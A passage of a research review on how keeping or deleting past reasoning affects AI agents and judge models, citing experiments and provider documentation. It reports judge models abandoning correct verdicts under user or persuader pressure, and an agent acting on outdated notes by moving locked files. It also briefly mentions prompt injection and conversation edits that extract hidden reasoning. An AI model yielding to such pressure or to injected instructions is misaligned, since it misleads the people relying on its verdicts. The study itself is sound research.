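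Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, did a similar swap with questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. They edited the passages to change the correct answer, had a model write a trace from one version, and then asked for the answer with the other version in the prompt. When the model had to answer immediately after the old trace, it repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6–87.0% of conflicts, depending on the model and the question set.

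They tried several ways of making Qwen3-14B follow the current passages on one of these sets:

| What the model did with the old trace | Answers that followed the current passages |
|---|---|
| Answered straight after it | 14.1% |
| Answered after an instruction to check it against the passages | 12.9% |
| Answered in a separate call, with the trace first and the passages last | 60.1% |
| Reasoned again, with the trace presented as possibly outdated notes | 86.6% |

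Telling the model to check its old reasoning had no effect, while having it reason again solved most of the problem. The separate call helped largely because the passages came last. Reversing the order removed most of the call's advantage in two of the three models tested.

Li, Shi and Li also deleted the trace in cases where it agreed with the passages. Accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the model answered right after the trace or in a separate call, even though the two setups gave very different results when the trace and passages conflicted. Deleting reasoning can therefore show that a model benefits from it, but not whether the model would stick to it once it was wrong.

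### Shorter new reasoning when the old reasoning stays

The agent also wrote less new reasoning when the harness kept its old traces. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters per turn when the harness deleted its earlier traces and about 3,600 when it kept them. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 1,200 when the harness kept only commands and about 800 when it kept everything. Violation rates stayed similar, so the shorter reasoning did no obvious harm. It might not make the agent cheaper to run, since the model has to process a much longer prompt.

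Part of the difference for Qwen3-8B may come from traces that got stuck. When the model reasoned about the 400 saved decisions with only the old commands in view, 112 traces reached the limit of 6,000 tokens, compared with 5 when everything was kept. Most traces that reached the limit ended by repeating the same passage.

The agent may have written less because it could reuse its earlier conclusions, but a longer context can have this effect even if nothing in it is useful. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models a difficult mathematics problem either alone or after an exchange about a different problem. The unrelated exchange cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning from 28,771 tokens to 17,404 and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.0%. On easier problems, which the paper examined more closely, the models reached a first answer only slightly sooner and saved tokens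 mostly by checking it less. Separating these explanations in the file task would require replacing the old traces with unrelated text of the same length.

The effect doesn't always go in this direction. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of dialogue. Keeping old reasoning shortened the new traces in social role-play and emotional support but lengthened them in charity appeals and price negotiations. The format of the history evidently matters too. With old reasoning kept in both formats, traces were 35–62% shorter when the researchers presented each dialogue as a series of tool calls than when they presented it as an ordinary chat.

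Mouseli and Moayedi also ran Qwen3-8B on a plain-text transcript, without the chat format's separate space for reasoning. When the old reasoning was deleted, leaving only commands in the earlier turns, 87% of new turns had fewer than 20 characters of reasoning, compared with 13% when the old reasoning stayed. The violation rate was 17.7% without the old reasoning and 7.6% with it. The model was probably imitating the bare commands in its history, so much of this difference comes from the model writing less new reasoning rather than from losing access to the old reasoning.

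### The same deletion in other models

Mouseli and Moayedi tested small models from one developer, Alibaba, on one small task. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with eight models on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. They deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept those turns' actions and results, as well as the reasoning in the current turn. An automatic checker decided whether each session succeeded.

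| Model | Success with old reasoning | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |

The Qwen3-8B result agrees with the small effect of keeping old reasoning in the file task. But a model that succeeds just as often without its old reasoning may need more tool calls. On one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 tool calls with its old reasoning and 410 without it. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a benefit of about 3–5% from keeping old reasoning for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark, so the benefit may depend on how the harness arranges the history, even for one model.

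Baichuan-M2-32B failed almost completely without its old reasoning. In one example, it stopped after a single call on a task it had finished in four calls with the reasoning kept. Such a complete failure may be due more to the unfamiliar format of the history than to missing information, but the experiment can't distinguish the two. Model size doesn't predict the outcome either, since the other two 32-billion-parameter models hardly changed.

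## Keeping or dropping past reasoning in deployed agents

Li, Jia and colleagues chose to delete old reasoning, but developers who build on a commercial model get the provider's default unless they change it. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all moved their defaults toward keeping old reasoning.

### Tool calls and user messages

The rules depend on whether the user has written a new message since the model did its reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* defines a turn as everything from a user's prompt to the model's final reply. Suppose the clinic's manager asks the agent to add a way for patients to cancel bookings, and the agent reads three files, edits two and runs a test before it replies. These six tool calls belong to one turn, but the harness sends the model a new request after each, so reasoning can be lost in the middle of a turn as well as at the end.

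Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, distinguishes two modes. In interleaved thinking, the model reasons between tool calls, and the reasoning stays in the context until the user's next message. In preserved thinking, the reasoning stays after that message too. The table gives the 2026 rules for keeping or dropping reasoning, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Thought Signatures* and Fireworks' documentation.

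| Models | Reasoning between tool calls in one turn | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before GPT-5.6 | Stays if the developer sends it back | Dropped by default |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Stays if the developer sends it back | Stays by default |
| Anthropic, older models | Developer must send it back | Dropped by default |
| Anthropic, Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Developer must send it back | Stays by default |
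| Google, Gemini 3 series | Request fails if a tool call lacks it | Used from Gemini 3.5 Flash onward, if the developer sends it back |
| Open models with a switch | Stays if the harness sends it back | Depends on the switch |

The OpenAI rows describe OpenAI's Responses interface. Coffey and Mital (2025) of OpenAI explain in *Why we built the Responses API* that the older Chat Completions interface drops the reasoning after every call, even between two tool calls in one turn. Even in Responses, the "all_turns" setting keeps reasoning from every turn only if the request contains the old reasoning or links to a stored response.

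The open models have similar switches under different names. According to Featherless' *retainsReasoningHistory*, a page of documentation for an agent toolkit, developers can keep all reasoning in GLM models by setting "clear_thinking" to false, and in Kimi and Qwen models by setting "preserve_thinking" to true. These settings work only if the harness also resends the reasoning from every turn, including turns without tool calls. Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek-v4-Flash retains earlier reasoning only in conversations that use tools.

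Fireworks advises developers to treat old reasoning the same way when serving a model as they did when training it. If preservation is on in the official Qwen template but the harness hasn't sent the old reasoning, the template inserts an empty reasoning section into each earlier turn whose reasoning is missing. This makes the history misleading, because the model appears to have acted without thinking. Mouseli and Moayedi's plain-text agent often imitated a history of bare commands, but nobody has shown that Qwen's empty sections have the same effect.

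### Encrypted reasoning and edited histories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt the reasoning that developers store and send back. Anthropic's servers decrypt each block and put the original reasoning into the model's context. Any readable version Anthropic provides is a summary by a different model, and Claude never receives it. Coffey and Mital say that OpenAI hides the raw text because it can contain false or harmful statements and competitors could use it.

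Researchers in the file-lock experiments could correct one outdated sentence in an old trace, but encryption prevents developers from doing this. They have to delete the whole block or add a correction later in the conversation. Anthropic also doesn't allow developers to remove a block from between two others that they keep, so to delete one such block they must also delete all the reasoning before it or all the reasoning after it.

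Anthropic has another rule, also called "preserved thinking", for conversations whose earlier text has changed. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that on the company's newest models, each thinking block is tied to the instructions, the list of tools and every message that came before it. If any of these change, the request can fail with an error. The developer can instead have the service drop the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without them.

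Suppose the first message to the clinic agent gives the wrong opening hours, and the harness corrects that message in place after forty calls. Every later thinking block then fails the check, including the comparison of databases, which had nothing to do with opening hours. If the developer has chosen to drop blocks that fail, Claude can still read "I'll use SQLite" but not the reasons for it. Anthropic therefore tells developers to add to a conversation without changing what is already there. The harness could leave the old message alone and send the correct hours in a new one.

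The rule is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's output. A support article from Anthropic, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains that users could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to make Claude print its hidden reasoning. The rule applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For some slightly older models, such as Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. According to the article, client-side compaction is probably the most common reason developers need to change their programs.

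OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2. If a developer rewrites an old tool result, the service removes the reasoning that follows it. Deleting a whole item doesn't by itself trigger the check. The check can help when the old result was wrong, because it removes conclusions based on the error, but it also removes unrelated reasoning from the same part of the conversation.

Reasoning can also disappear when a different model takes over. Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks, so after a switch it receives Fable's replies and actions without the reasoning behind them. A harness may make this switch automatically, for example after Fable refuses a request. If the harness has kept the blocks, Fable can read them again when it returns, but by then Opus may have made decisions without access to them. OpenAI's models likewise can't use reasoning from another model family, so GPT-5.6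 doesn't receive GPT-5.5's reasoning.

### Scores with and without old reasoning

The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) compared its open model M2 with and without the reasoning from earlier rounds.

| Benchmark | Task | With old reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with a simulated user | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 44.0 | 31.4 |
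| GAIA | Questions that require several tools | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Questions that require web searches | 72.0 | 66.0 |

The smallest gain was in bug fixing, perhaps because a coding agent can read its earlier work in the files it has edited. Apart from τ²-Bench, these benchmarks normally start with one request and have no further user messages, so they mainly test reasoning kept between tool calls. All five scores measure task success. MiniMax also says that keeping reasoning reduces drift and repeated mistakes, but it gives no counts of either. It doesn't report how many runs each score is based on.

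*AutoForge* (2025), a paper on automatically building practice environments for agents, reports that interleaved thinking significantly improved performance. The researchers compared models with and without it during both training and use, so the improvement includes whatever the models learned from training with it. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a harness deleted the reasoning of an agent that was already trained.

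Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, an earlier customer-service benchmark, through Responses than through Chat Completions. They attribute the whole difference to preserved reasoning but don't give the two scores. According to OpenAI's current documentation, GPT-5 drops reasoning from earlier turns by default even in Responses. If that default already applied in 2025, the gain came from reasoning kept between tool calls, not across user messages. This result also measures task success, and it comes from a post that promotes the newer interface.

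OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a larger difference. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must discover the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes about them. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens.

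OpenAI changed both settings for the published comparison, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. It also trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the official harness gave GPT-5.6 Sol less information and a kind of history unlike the one it was trained on.

This comparison provides some evidence about repeated work. OpenAI observed that the model spent less time thinking before each action once it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. The score depends on how efficiently the model acts compared with people, so repeating failed experiments would lower it. But OpenAI didn't count how often the model returned to a rejected idea or reversed a plan.

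Chen and colleagues found less benefit in conversations. When they preserved Qwen3.8-Flash's reasoning across user turns, its average results fell in social role-play, emotional support and charity appeals. Only its average margin in price negotiations improved, from 0.51 to 0.57. The model also reused phrases from earlier turns less often in its new reasoning when it could see the old reasoning, perhaps because it had less need to write the same thoughts again. However, repeated phrases are only a rough sign of repeated decisions.

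Researchers could directly test how dropping old reasoning affects an agent by starting many runs from the same saved history, half with the reasoning and half without it. They could then count how often the agent repeats an identical tool call, undoes its own edit or reopens a settled choice when nothing relevant has changed. They would also need to introduce some relevant changes to check whether the agent reconsiders its decisions when it should.

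### The Claude Code bug of spring 2026

A version of this deletion happened by accident in Claude Code, which normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the history so that Claude can see why it made earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 26, 2026 change that was meant to clear older thinking once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

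The plan made sense because Anthropic's servers discard cached text after a period of inactivity and have to process the whole conversation again when the user returns. Removing old thinking first would leave less text to process. InfoQ (2026) reported an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns to a session with 900,000 tokens of context. Processing all of them again would use a significant share of that user's allowance.

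Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing the thinking at every later turn. With each request, it sent an instruction to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using tools, Claude lost even the reasoning from its current task. Anthropic writes that Claude continued working "increasingly without memory of why", and links this to users' reports of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

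Unlike the benchmark scores, these reports describe repeated behavior in a deployed agent, but they don't show how often it occurred. For much of the same period, from March 4 to April 7, Claude Code's default reasoning effort was also lower, which some users experienced as a loss of intelligence too. Anthropic's tests initially failed to reproduce the problems, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle.

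A difference in tasks may explain why the post-mortem seems to conflict with Mouseli and Moayedi's finding that writing new reasoning helped their agent far more than keeping old reasoning. Their agent could work out the state of each lock from a short list of events. A coding agent may have rejected an approach for reasons that appear in no file or message, and without that reasoning it can easily try the approach again.

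### Weighing the costs

Old reasoning takes up space in the model's context. OpenAI says that a response can require from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If the clinic agent wrote 5,000 in each of forty calls, it would accumulate 200,000 tokens of old reasoning. Anthropic bills retained thinking as input, and Google suggests clearing old reasoning in long conversations or for simple queries to save money. OpenAI recommends its "current_turn" setting, which ignores reasoning from earlier turns, when the model no longer needs that reasoning.

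Deleting reasoning can also cost money, because the model may have to write it again. Suppose a cached input token costs one-fiftieth as much as an output token. Keeping a 2,000-token trace for forty more calls then costs as much as writing 1,600 new tokens. The trace pays for itself if it saves the model an average of 40 reasoning tokens per call. Deletion also changes the text the cache depends on. Anthropic believes repeated cache misses caused by the Claude Code bug used up users' allowances faster than expected. Coffey and Mital report 40–80% better use of the cache with Responses than with Chat Completions in OpenAI's internal tests.

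Apart from cost, developers may delete old reasoning because it contains a mistake or an outdated conclusion, like the notes that led Mouseli and Moayedi's direct agent to move locked files. It may also repeat a password or follow instructions that an attacker hid in a document. Anthropic tells developers who remove such text from a conversation to also remove every thinking block that comes after the text first appears. Yet it states in its guide, without giving figures, that preserving thinking has "no negative effect on model performance". Chen and colleagues' results show that this isn't true of every model and task.

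Short notes may be a compromise between keeping and dropping past reasoning. Several recent Claude models can write a progress update before a tool call, stating what they have just found and what they will do next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can write these updates even when the developer has turned off the longer reasoning it does at the start of a response. The updates resemble the notes that helped Mouseli and Moayedi's direct agents most, which combined a fact with an action. But Anthropic delivers the updates as thinking blocks, so a harness that deletes every thinking block will also delete them.

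## Judge models that must rule again

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually ones that other models wrote. Developers use judges to rank models, choose training examples and decide whether an agent's draft is good enough to send. Some systems split the judging between two calls, one that collects the evidence and one that decides. A judge often has to rule on the same work twice, for example when an agent revises a rejected draft or a user disputes a verdict. The second ruling depends on what the harness kept from the first, which could be the verdict, the reasons, both or neither.

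A judge may also change its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues had thirteen models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. In nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where one model had written all the answers, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did not prefer the same answer in both orders. Human evaluators were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

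### Deciding from saved notes

Feng and colleagues had judges write their own scoring criteria, which reduced this inconsistency by 16.1%, so notes can help a judge. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested whether notes can also replace the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 used four procedures to judge 1,500 pairs of answers for which people's preferences were already known.

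| Procedure | What the deciding call reads | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The question and both answers | 1 |
| Structured | The same, with an instruction to list criteria and exact evidence before deciding | 1 |
| Evidence lock | Only the notes from a call that read both answers | 2 |
| Pointwise lock | Only two sets of notes, each from a call that read one answer | 3 |

Two judges, four procedures and both orders of each pair gave 24,000 judgments in total. The next table shows how often the verdict matched the human preference and how often it changed when Singh swapped the answers. The swap figures for the structured and pointwise procedures come from adding Singh's reported differences to the standard figures.

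| Procedure | Agreement, Claude | Agreement, GPT-5 | Changed by swapping, Claude | Changed by swapping, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | 18.6% | 12.7% |

Structured judging did about as well as standard judging, so asking for evidence caused no harm. Compared with structured judging, the evidence lock lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5. It also raised the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers, by 9.5 and 8.0 points respectively. Claude wrote an average of 4,183 tokens per judgment with the evidence lock, compared with 1,864 for structured judging.

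Suppose someone describes the clinic and asks which database to use, and the two answers recommend SQLite and PostgreSQL. The notes from the first call might list SQLite as simpler and PostgreSQL as better able to cope with growth. The second call doesn't receive the question, so it has no basis for judging which advantage matters more unless the notes also mention that the clinic has nobody to look after a server.

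Singh found some evidence of such omissions. A separate model found that 72.1% of Claude's explanations under structured judging, and 65.2% under the evidence lock, mentioned the consideration that had decided the matter for the human raters. However, for both judges, the loss relative to standard judging was smallest on HelpSteer3, the dataset with the longest answers. This suggests that the loss didn't come simply from condensing long answers into notes, but the evidence is only weak because the three datasets differ in other ways too.

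The evidence lock changes several things at once, so the design can't isolate one cause. It adds a call, fixes the notes so the judge can't correct them, and removes the question and answers from the second call's input. It also forbids the first call's output from stating which answer is better, so the second call receives reasons without a decision. Two further versions would help separate these causes. In one, the second call would receive the original question and answers along with the notes. In the other, the first call's output could include which answer is better.

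Chance may explain part of the rise in order-dependent verdicts. Neither provider allows a temperature of 0 when reasoning is on, so each call can produce different notes or a different verdict from the same input. A procedure with two or three calls has more opportunities to vary. Repeating each procedure with the answers in the same order would show how much of the inconsistency is due to chance. Ties could contribute to the drop in agreement. The judges could declare a tie, but the human preference was always for one answer, so a tie never counted as agreement. Singh doesn't report how often each procedure produced a tie.

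Other research supports the idea that losing the source material does damage. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used seven public benchmarks and varied only what a judge could see. When a system revised its answers on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the material the answers had to respect, they ended up worse than before any revision, on both instruction following and question answering. On instruction following, the loss grew with each round. They also found that about a tenth of the source provided almost all of its benefit, so short notes might be enough if they contained the right tenth.

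Restoring the source doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied fact-checking judges that could label the evidence on a claim as supporting, refuting, conflicting or insufficient. On 150 claims whose correct label was "conflicting", four judges chose a side 21.3–48.0% of the time, although the instructions told them not to. Xu then asked the judges in a fresh context whether the evidence conflicted. The two judges that gave usable results recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly chosen a side. The judges had all the evidence when they gave their original verdicts, so missing text did not cause these errors.

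### A score left over from an earlier draft

In a revision loop, the judge can read the new draft in full but may also see how an earlier draft scored. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* measured the effect of that score on the next one. The researchers used 20 fixed texts, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models scored every text from 0 to 5 in three conditions:

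- **No record:** the judge received the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
- **Revision:** the prompt also stated that the text was a revision.
- **Prior score:** the prompt stated that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

The researchers drew the earlier score at random from 0 to just under 4, the threshold for acceptance. The score therefore contained no information about the text, but they didn't tell the judge this. They made 192,000 calls, 100 for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature.

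The table compares the prior-score condition with the no-record condition. Cohen's *d* is the change in the average score divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's *d* | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
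| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

The drop in the average score was statistically clear for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest *d* because its scores varied so little that even a small shift stood out. The acceptance rate matters more to a developer. When shown an earlier score, Claude would have rejected many texts that it accepted without one. The effect was weakest for code review, at −0.047 on average, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other kinds of text.

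Psychologists call the pull of a number someone has just seen "anchoring," but the number itself may not have caused the change in the judges' scores. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 with no record to 4.36 with a prior score, and it hardly mattered whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, however, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. The prompt also added an attempt number along with the score. Every prior score was a failing one, so the judges may have become stricter because they were looking at rejected work. Testing high prior scores and replacing the score with an irrelevant number would help distinguish these explanations.

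The effect also differs from the choice-supportive bias in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, because nothing in the prompt identified the earlier score as the judge's own. A judge can reasonably take another reviewer's opinion into account, but this opinion was about an earlier draft, and "Prior score: 3.2" doesn't show what was wrong with that draft. With only the score, the judge can't tell whether the revision has fixed the problem, whereas it could check for a missing citation if it knew that was why the earlier draft had lost points.

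The researchers tried two remedies on a single summary, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In one, they instructed the judge to analyze each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision information.

| Added instruction | Average with no record | Average with a prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
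| Analyze each criterion | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Disregard the record | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither instruction reduced the difference between the scores with and without a record. The warning raised the average score with a record from 3.817 to 4.043, just above the acceptance threshold, so a developer who looked only at those scores might think it had worked. But it raised the score without a record by a similar amount, and the text still scored almost half a point lower with a record.

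The warning worked better in a second experiment, with 441 messages from a company's compliance system. An older classifier had sorted them into three categories, and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 then classified the messages again. Of the 222 that the older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when it was given no earlier label and 25 when it was given the old, wrong one. For the 219 messages that the older classifier had got right, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier result, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 was given the wrong label.

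Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on the same 219 messages to 68.0% even without a record, and adding the wrong label lowered it further, to 62.6%. New reasoning therefore does not reliably remove the influence of an old verdict. The simplest remedy is to leave the old score out of the prompt, as in the no-record condition.

### Ten turns of pressure

Besides seeing an old score, a judge model may face an author who disputes its verdict and actively tries to change it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models under such pressure on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a response was safe, whether a statement was toxic and whether a person or an AI had written a text. Half the tasks required a choice between two labels, and half a rating from 1 to 5. The study counted a change when a model switched labels or, in most cases, moved its rating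 by at least two points. The researchers call such a change a "wiggle" and their set of tests the Wiggle Framework.

They first checked how often verdicts changed for trivial reasons. They repeated the same prompt ten times, added a random string that the judge was told to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, each judge changed 2–9% of its verdicts. They then challenged the original verdict for up to ten turns. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that had changed after the first and last turns.

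| Challenge | Two labels, turn 1 | Two labels, turn 10 | Five-point scale, turn 1 | Five-point scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| An argument for the opposite verdict | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| The same, attributed to an expert | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Three invented reviewers who all disagree | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| A mixture of the above | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
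| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

Repeating the claim about three invented reviewers changed more verdicts than mixing it with weaker challenges. The adaptive persuader at first changed no more verdicts than that claim did, but it kept changing them as the conversation went on. It could read and attack the judge's latest explanation.

According to the paper's summary, every model changed its verdicts 25–71% of the time under scripted pressure and 62–91% with the persuader. These ranges match per-task averages, not rates for individual models. The first covers the two-label tasks when the judges faced the three invented reviewers. The second covers all 14 tasks and appears to count a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded in a separate conversation. That way of counting would explain why the second range is higher than the 54.5%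 and 44.5% in the table.

The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases. When they repeated one safety task with an ordinary sample, scripted pressure changed 12–20% of verdicts, compared with 18–29% in the difficult sample. The persuader changed about 70% in both.

Stability under repetition didn't predict stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge in the trivial tests, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Initial disagreement among the nine judges was a better predictor, and verdicts were most likely to change in the cases where they had disagreed. That disagreement is also a reason to doubt that those cases have one clearly correct label.

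Three judges, Grok-4.1 Reasoning and both Gemini 3 models, ran with reasoning on. The other six, the OpenAI and Claude models and the standard version of Grok-4.1, ran with it off. Averaged over all six challenges, the reasoning judges kept 79–81% of their verdicts, and the others kept 42–70%. The closest comparison is between the two versions of Grok-4.1, which kept 81% with reasoning and 65% without it. This agrees with Li, Krishnan and Padman's finding that Qwen3-32B gave in less often when it reasoned. Yet the reasoning judges also varied the most in the trivial tests, perhaps because each new trace could differ.

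These judges could read their own earlier replies, but the replies didn't always contain reasons. The prompts for judging red-team conversations, in which a person tries to provoke harmful answers, asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. Several other prompts asked for only a verdict. The paper doesn't specify whether the reasoning judges could still see their earlier traces.

### When a changed verdict is an improvement

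Five of the six datasets in *Jagged Judges* had correct labels. On these, between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those caused by the persuader. Pressure therefore made the judges less accurate overall. But a judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts to lose, so these figures don't show that the judges were worse at keeping correct verdicts than wrong ones.

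Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 cases right. Under pressure it changes 20% of its correct verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones, so it loses 16 correct verdicts and fixes 8 mistakes. Two-thirds of the changes are for the worse, and accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, even though the judge was twice as likely to change a wrong verdict as a correct one. Researchers have to report the two rates separately to show this difference.

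Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, did so for eight models on multiple-choice questions. They paired each model's answer with another model's conflicting answer and reasoning, and presented the conflict in two ways. In one, a user raised the conflicting answer as an objection in the next turn. In the other, the model received both answers together in a new prompt and chose the more accurate one. The table shows averages across the eight models.

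| How the model received the conflicting answer | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| As a user's objection | 45% | 66% |
| Side by side with its own | 31% | 56% |

The models gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones in both settings. The objection made them give up more of both, especially correct ones, so the side-by-side comparison led to better results overall. GPT-4o mini was the exception and changed its answer more often in the side-by-side comparison. Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and presenting a disagreement as a comparison. A developer could handle appeals against a judge's verdict the same way, provided the new session includes the original case, which the second call in Singh's evidence lock leaves out.

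Pressure can also come from other judges. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven judge models voted independently, then voted again after seeing one another's opinions. Of the 270 changed votes for which the other six judges had a majority, 260 moved toward that majority, which could be sensible if the majority was usually right. But every judge changed its vote at least as often when the researchers replaced the real opinions with invented ones, which suggests that the judges were responding largely to how many judges held each view.

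### The missing test of a judge's old reasoning

No published experiment appears to vary only whether a judge keeps its own past reasoning between rounds. The closest studies also change something else. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes chat-based exams in which GPT-5.2 built up each grade turn by turn from a running record. When Claude Fable 5 graded the complete transcripts afresh, it gave the same grade in only 35% of 40 cases, though 80% were within one grade. The researchers repeated the fresh grading with GPT-5.2 and concluded that the grading method, not the model, had caused the difference. But the running record contained earlier conclusions as well as reasons, and the exam was read turn by turn in one method and as a complete transcript in the other.

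*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) comes closer to measuring commitment. Models debated moral dilemmas and gave a verdict in each round. The researchers then estimated each model's "inertia", which is how much more likely it was to choose a verdict because it had chosen that verdict in the previous round. Inertia is measured in log-odds, so a value of 1 multiplies the odds of repeating a verdict by about 2.7. The estimate accounts for the model's general preference among verdicts and for the dilemma itself, but a model's stable view of one particular dilemma would also look like inertia. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of seeing the old verdict from the effect of seeing the reasons for it.

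A suitable experiment could adapt Mouseli and Moayedi's method of branching from saved histories. A judge would read a case, reason about it and give a verdict. The researchers would then copy that history and vary only what remained of the judge's own text:

| Version | What remains from the first round |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the case |
| Verdict | The case and the verdict |
| Verdict and trace | The case, the verdict and the reasoning behind it |
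| Verdict and filler | The case, the verdict and unrelated text as long as the trace |

Every version would include the case, so the judge would never have to rely on its notes as it did under Singh's evidence lock. The judge would write new reasoning each time. Comparing the second and third versions would show the effect of keeping the old reasoning. The filler would control for context length, and the first version would show how often fresh verdicts agree. The researchers would need an open model, because they couldn't edit the encrypted traces of the large commercial ones.

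Each copy would then receive one of three messages: a neutral request to rule again, an objection with no new evidence, or a relevant correction, such as proof that a citation the judge had relied on was false. The results for the objection and the correction have to be interpreted together.

| Effect of keeping the trace on changes after an empty objection | Effect on changes after a relevant correction | Likely interpretation |
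|---|---|---|
| Fewer | As many or more | The old reasons help the judge tell the two apart |
| Fewer | Fewer | The old reasons make it more stubborn |
| No difference | No difference | The judge works out the reasons again or ignores the old ones |
| More | More | The old reasons give any challenge something to attack |

The adaptive persuader's success makes the last outcome plausible, at least when the challenger can also read the reasons. The experiment should therefore hide the trace from whoever writes the objections, or use the same objections in every version.

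The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If a judge changed 30% of its verdicts without the trace and 25% with it, researchers would need about 1,250 independent cases in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same cases in every version would reduce that number, but the 100 cases per task in *Jagged Judges* would probably still be too few.

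## Replacing an agent's history with a summary

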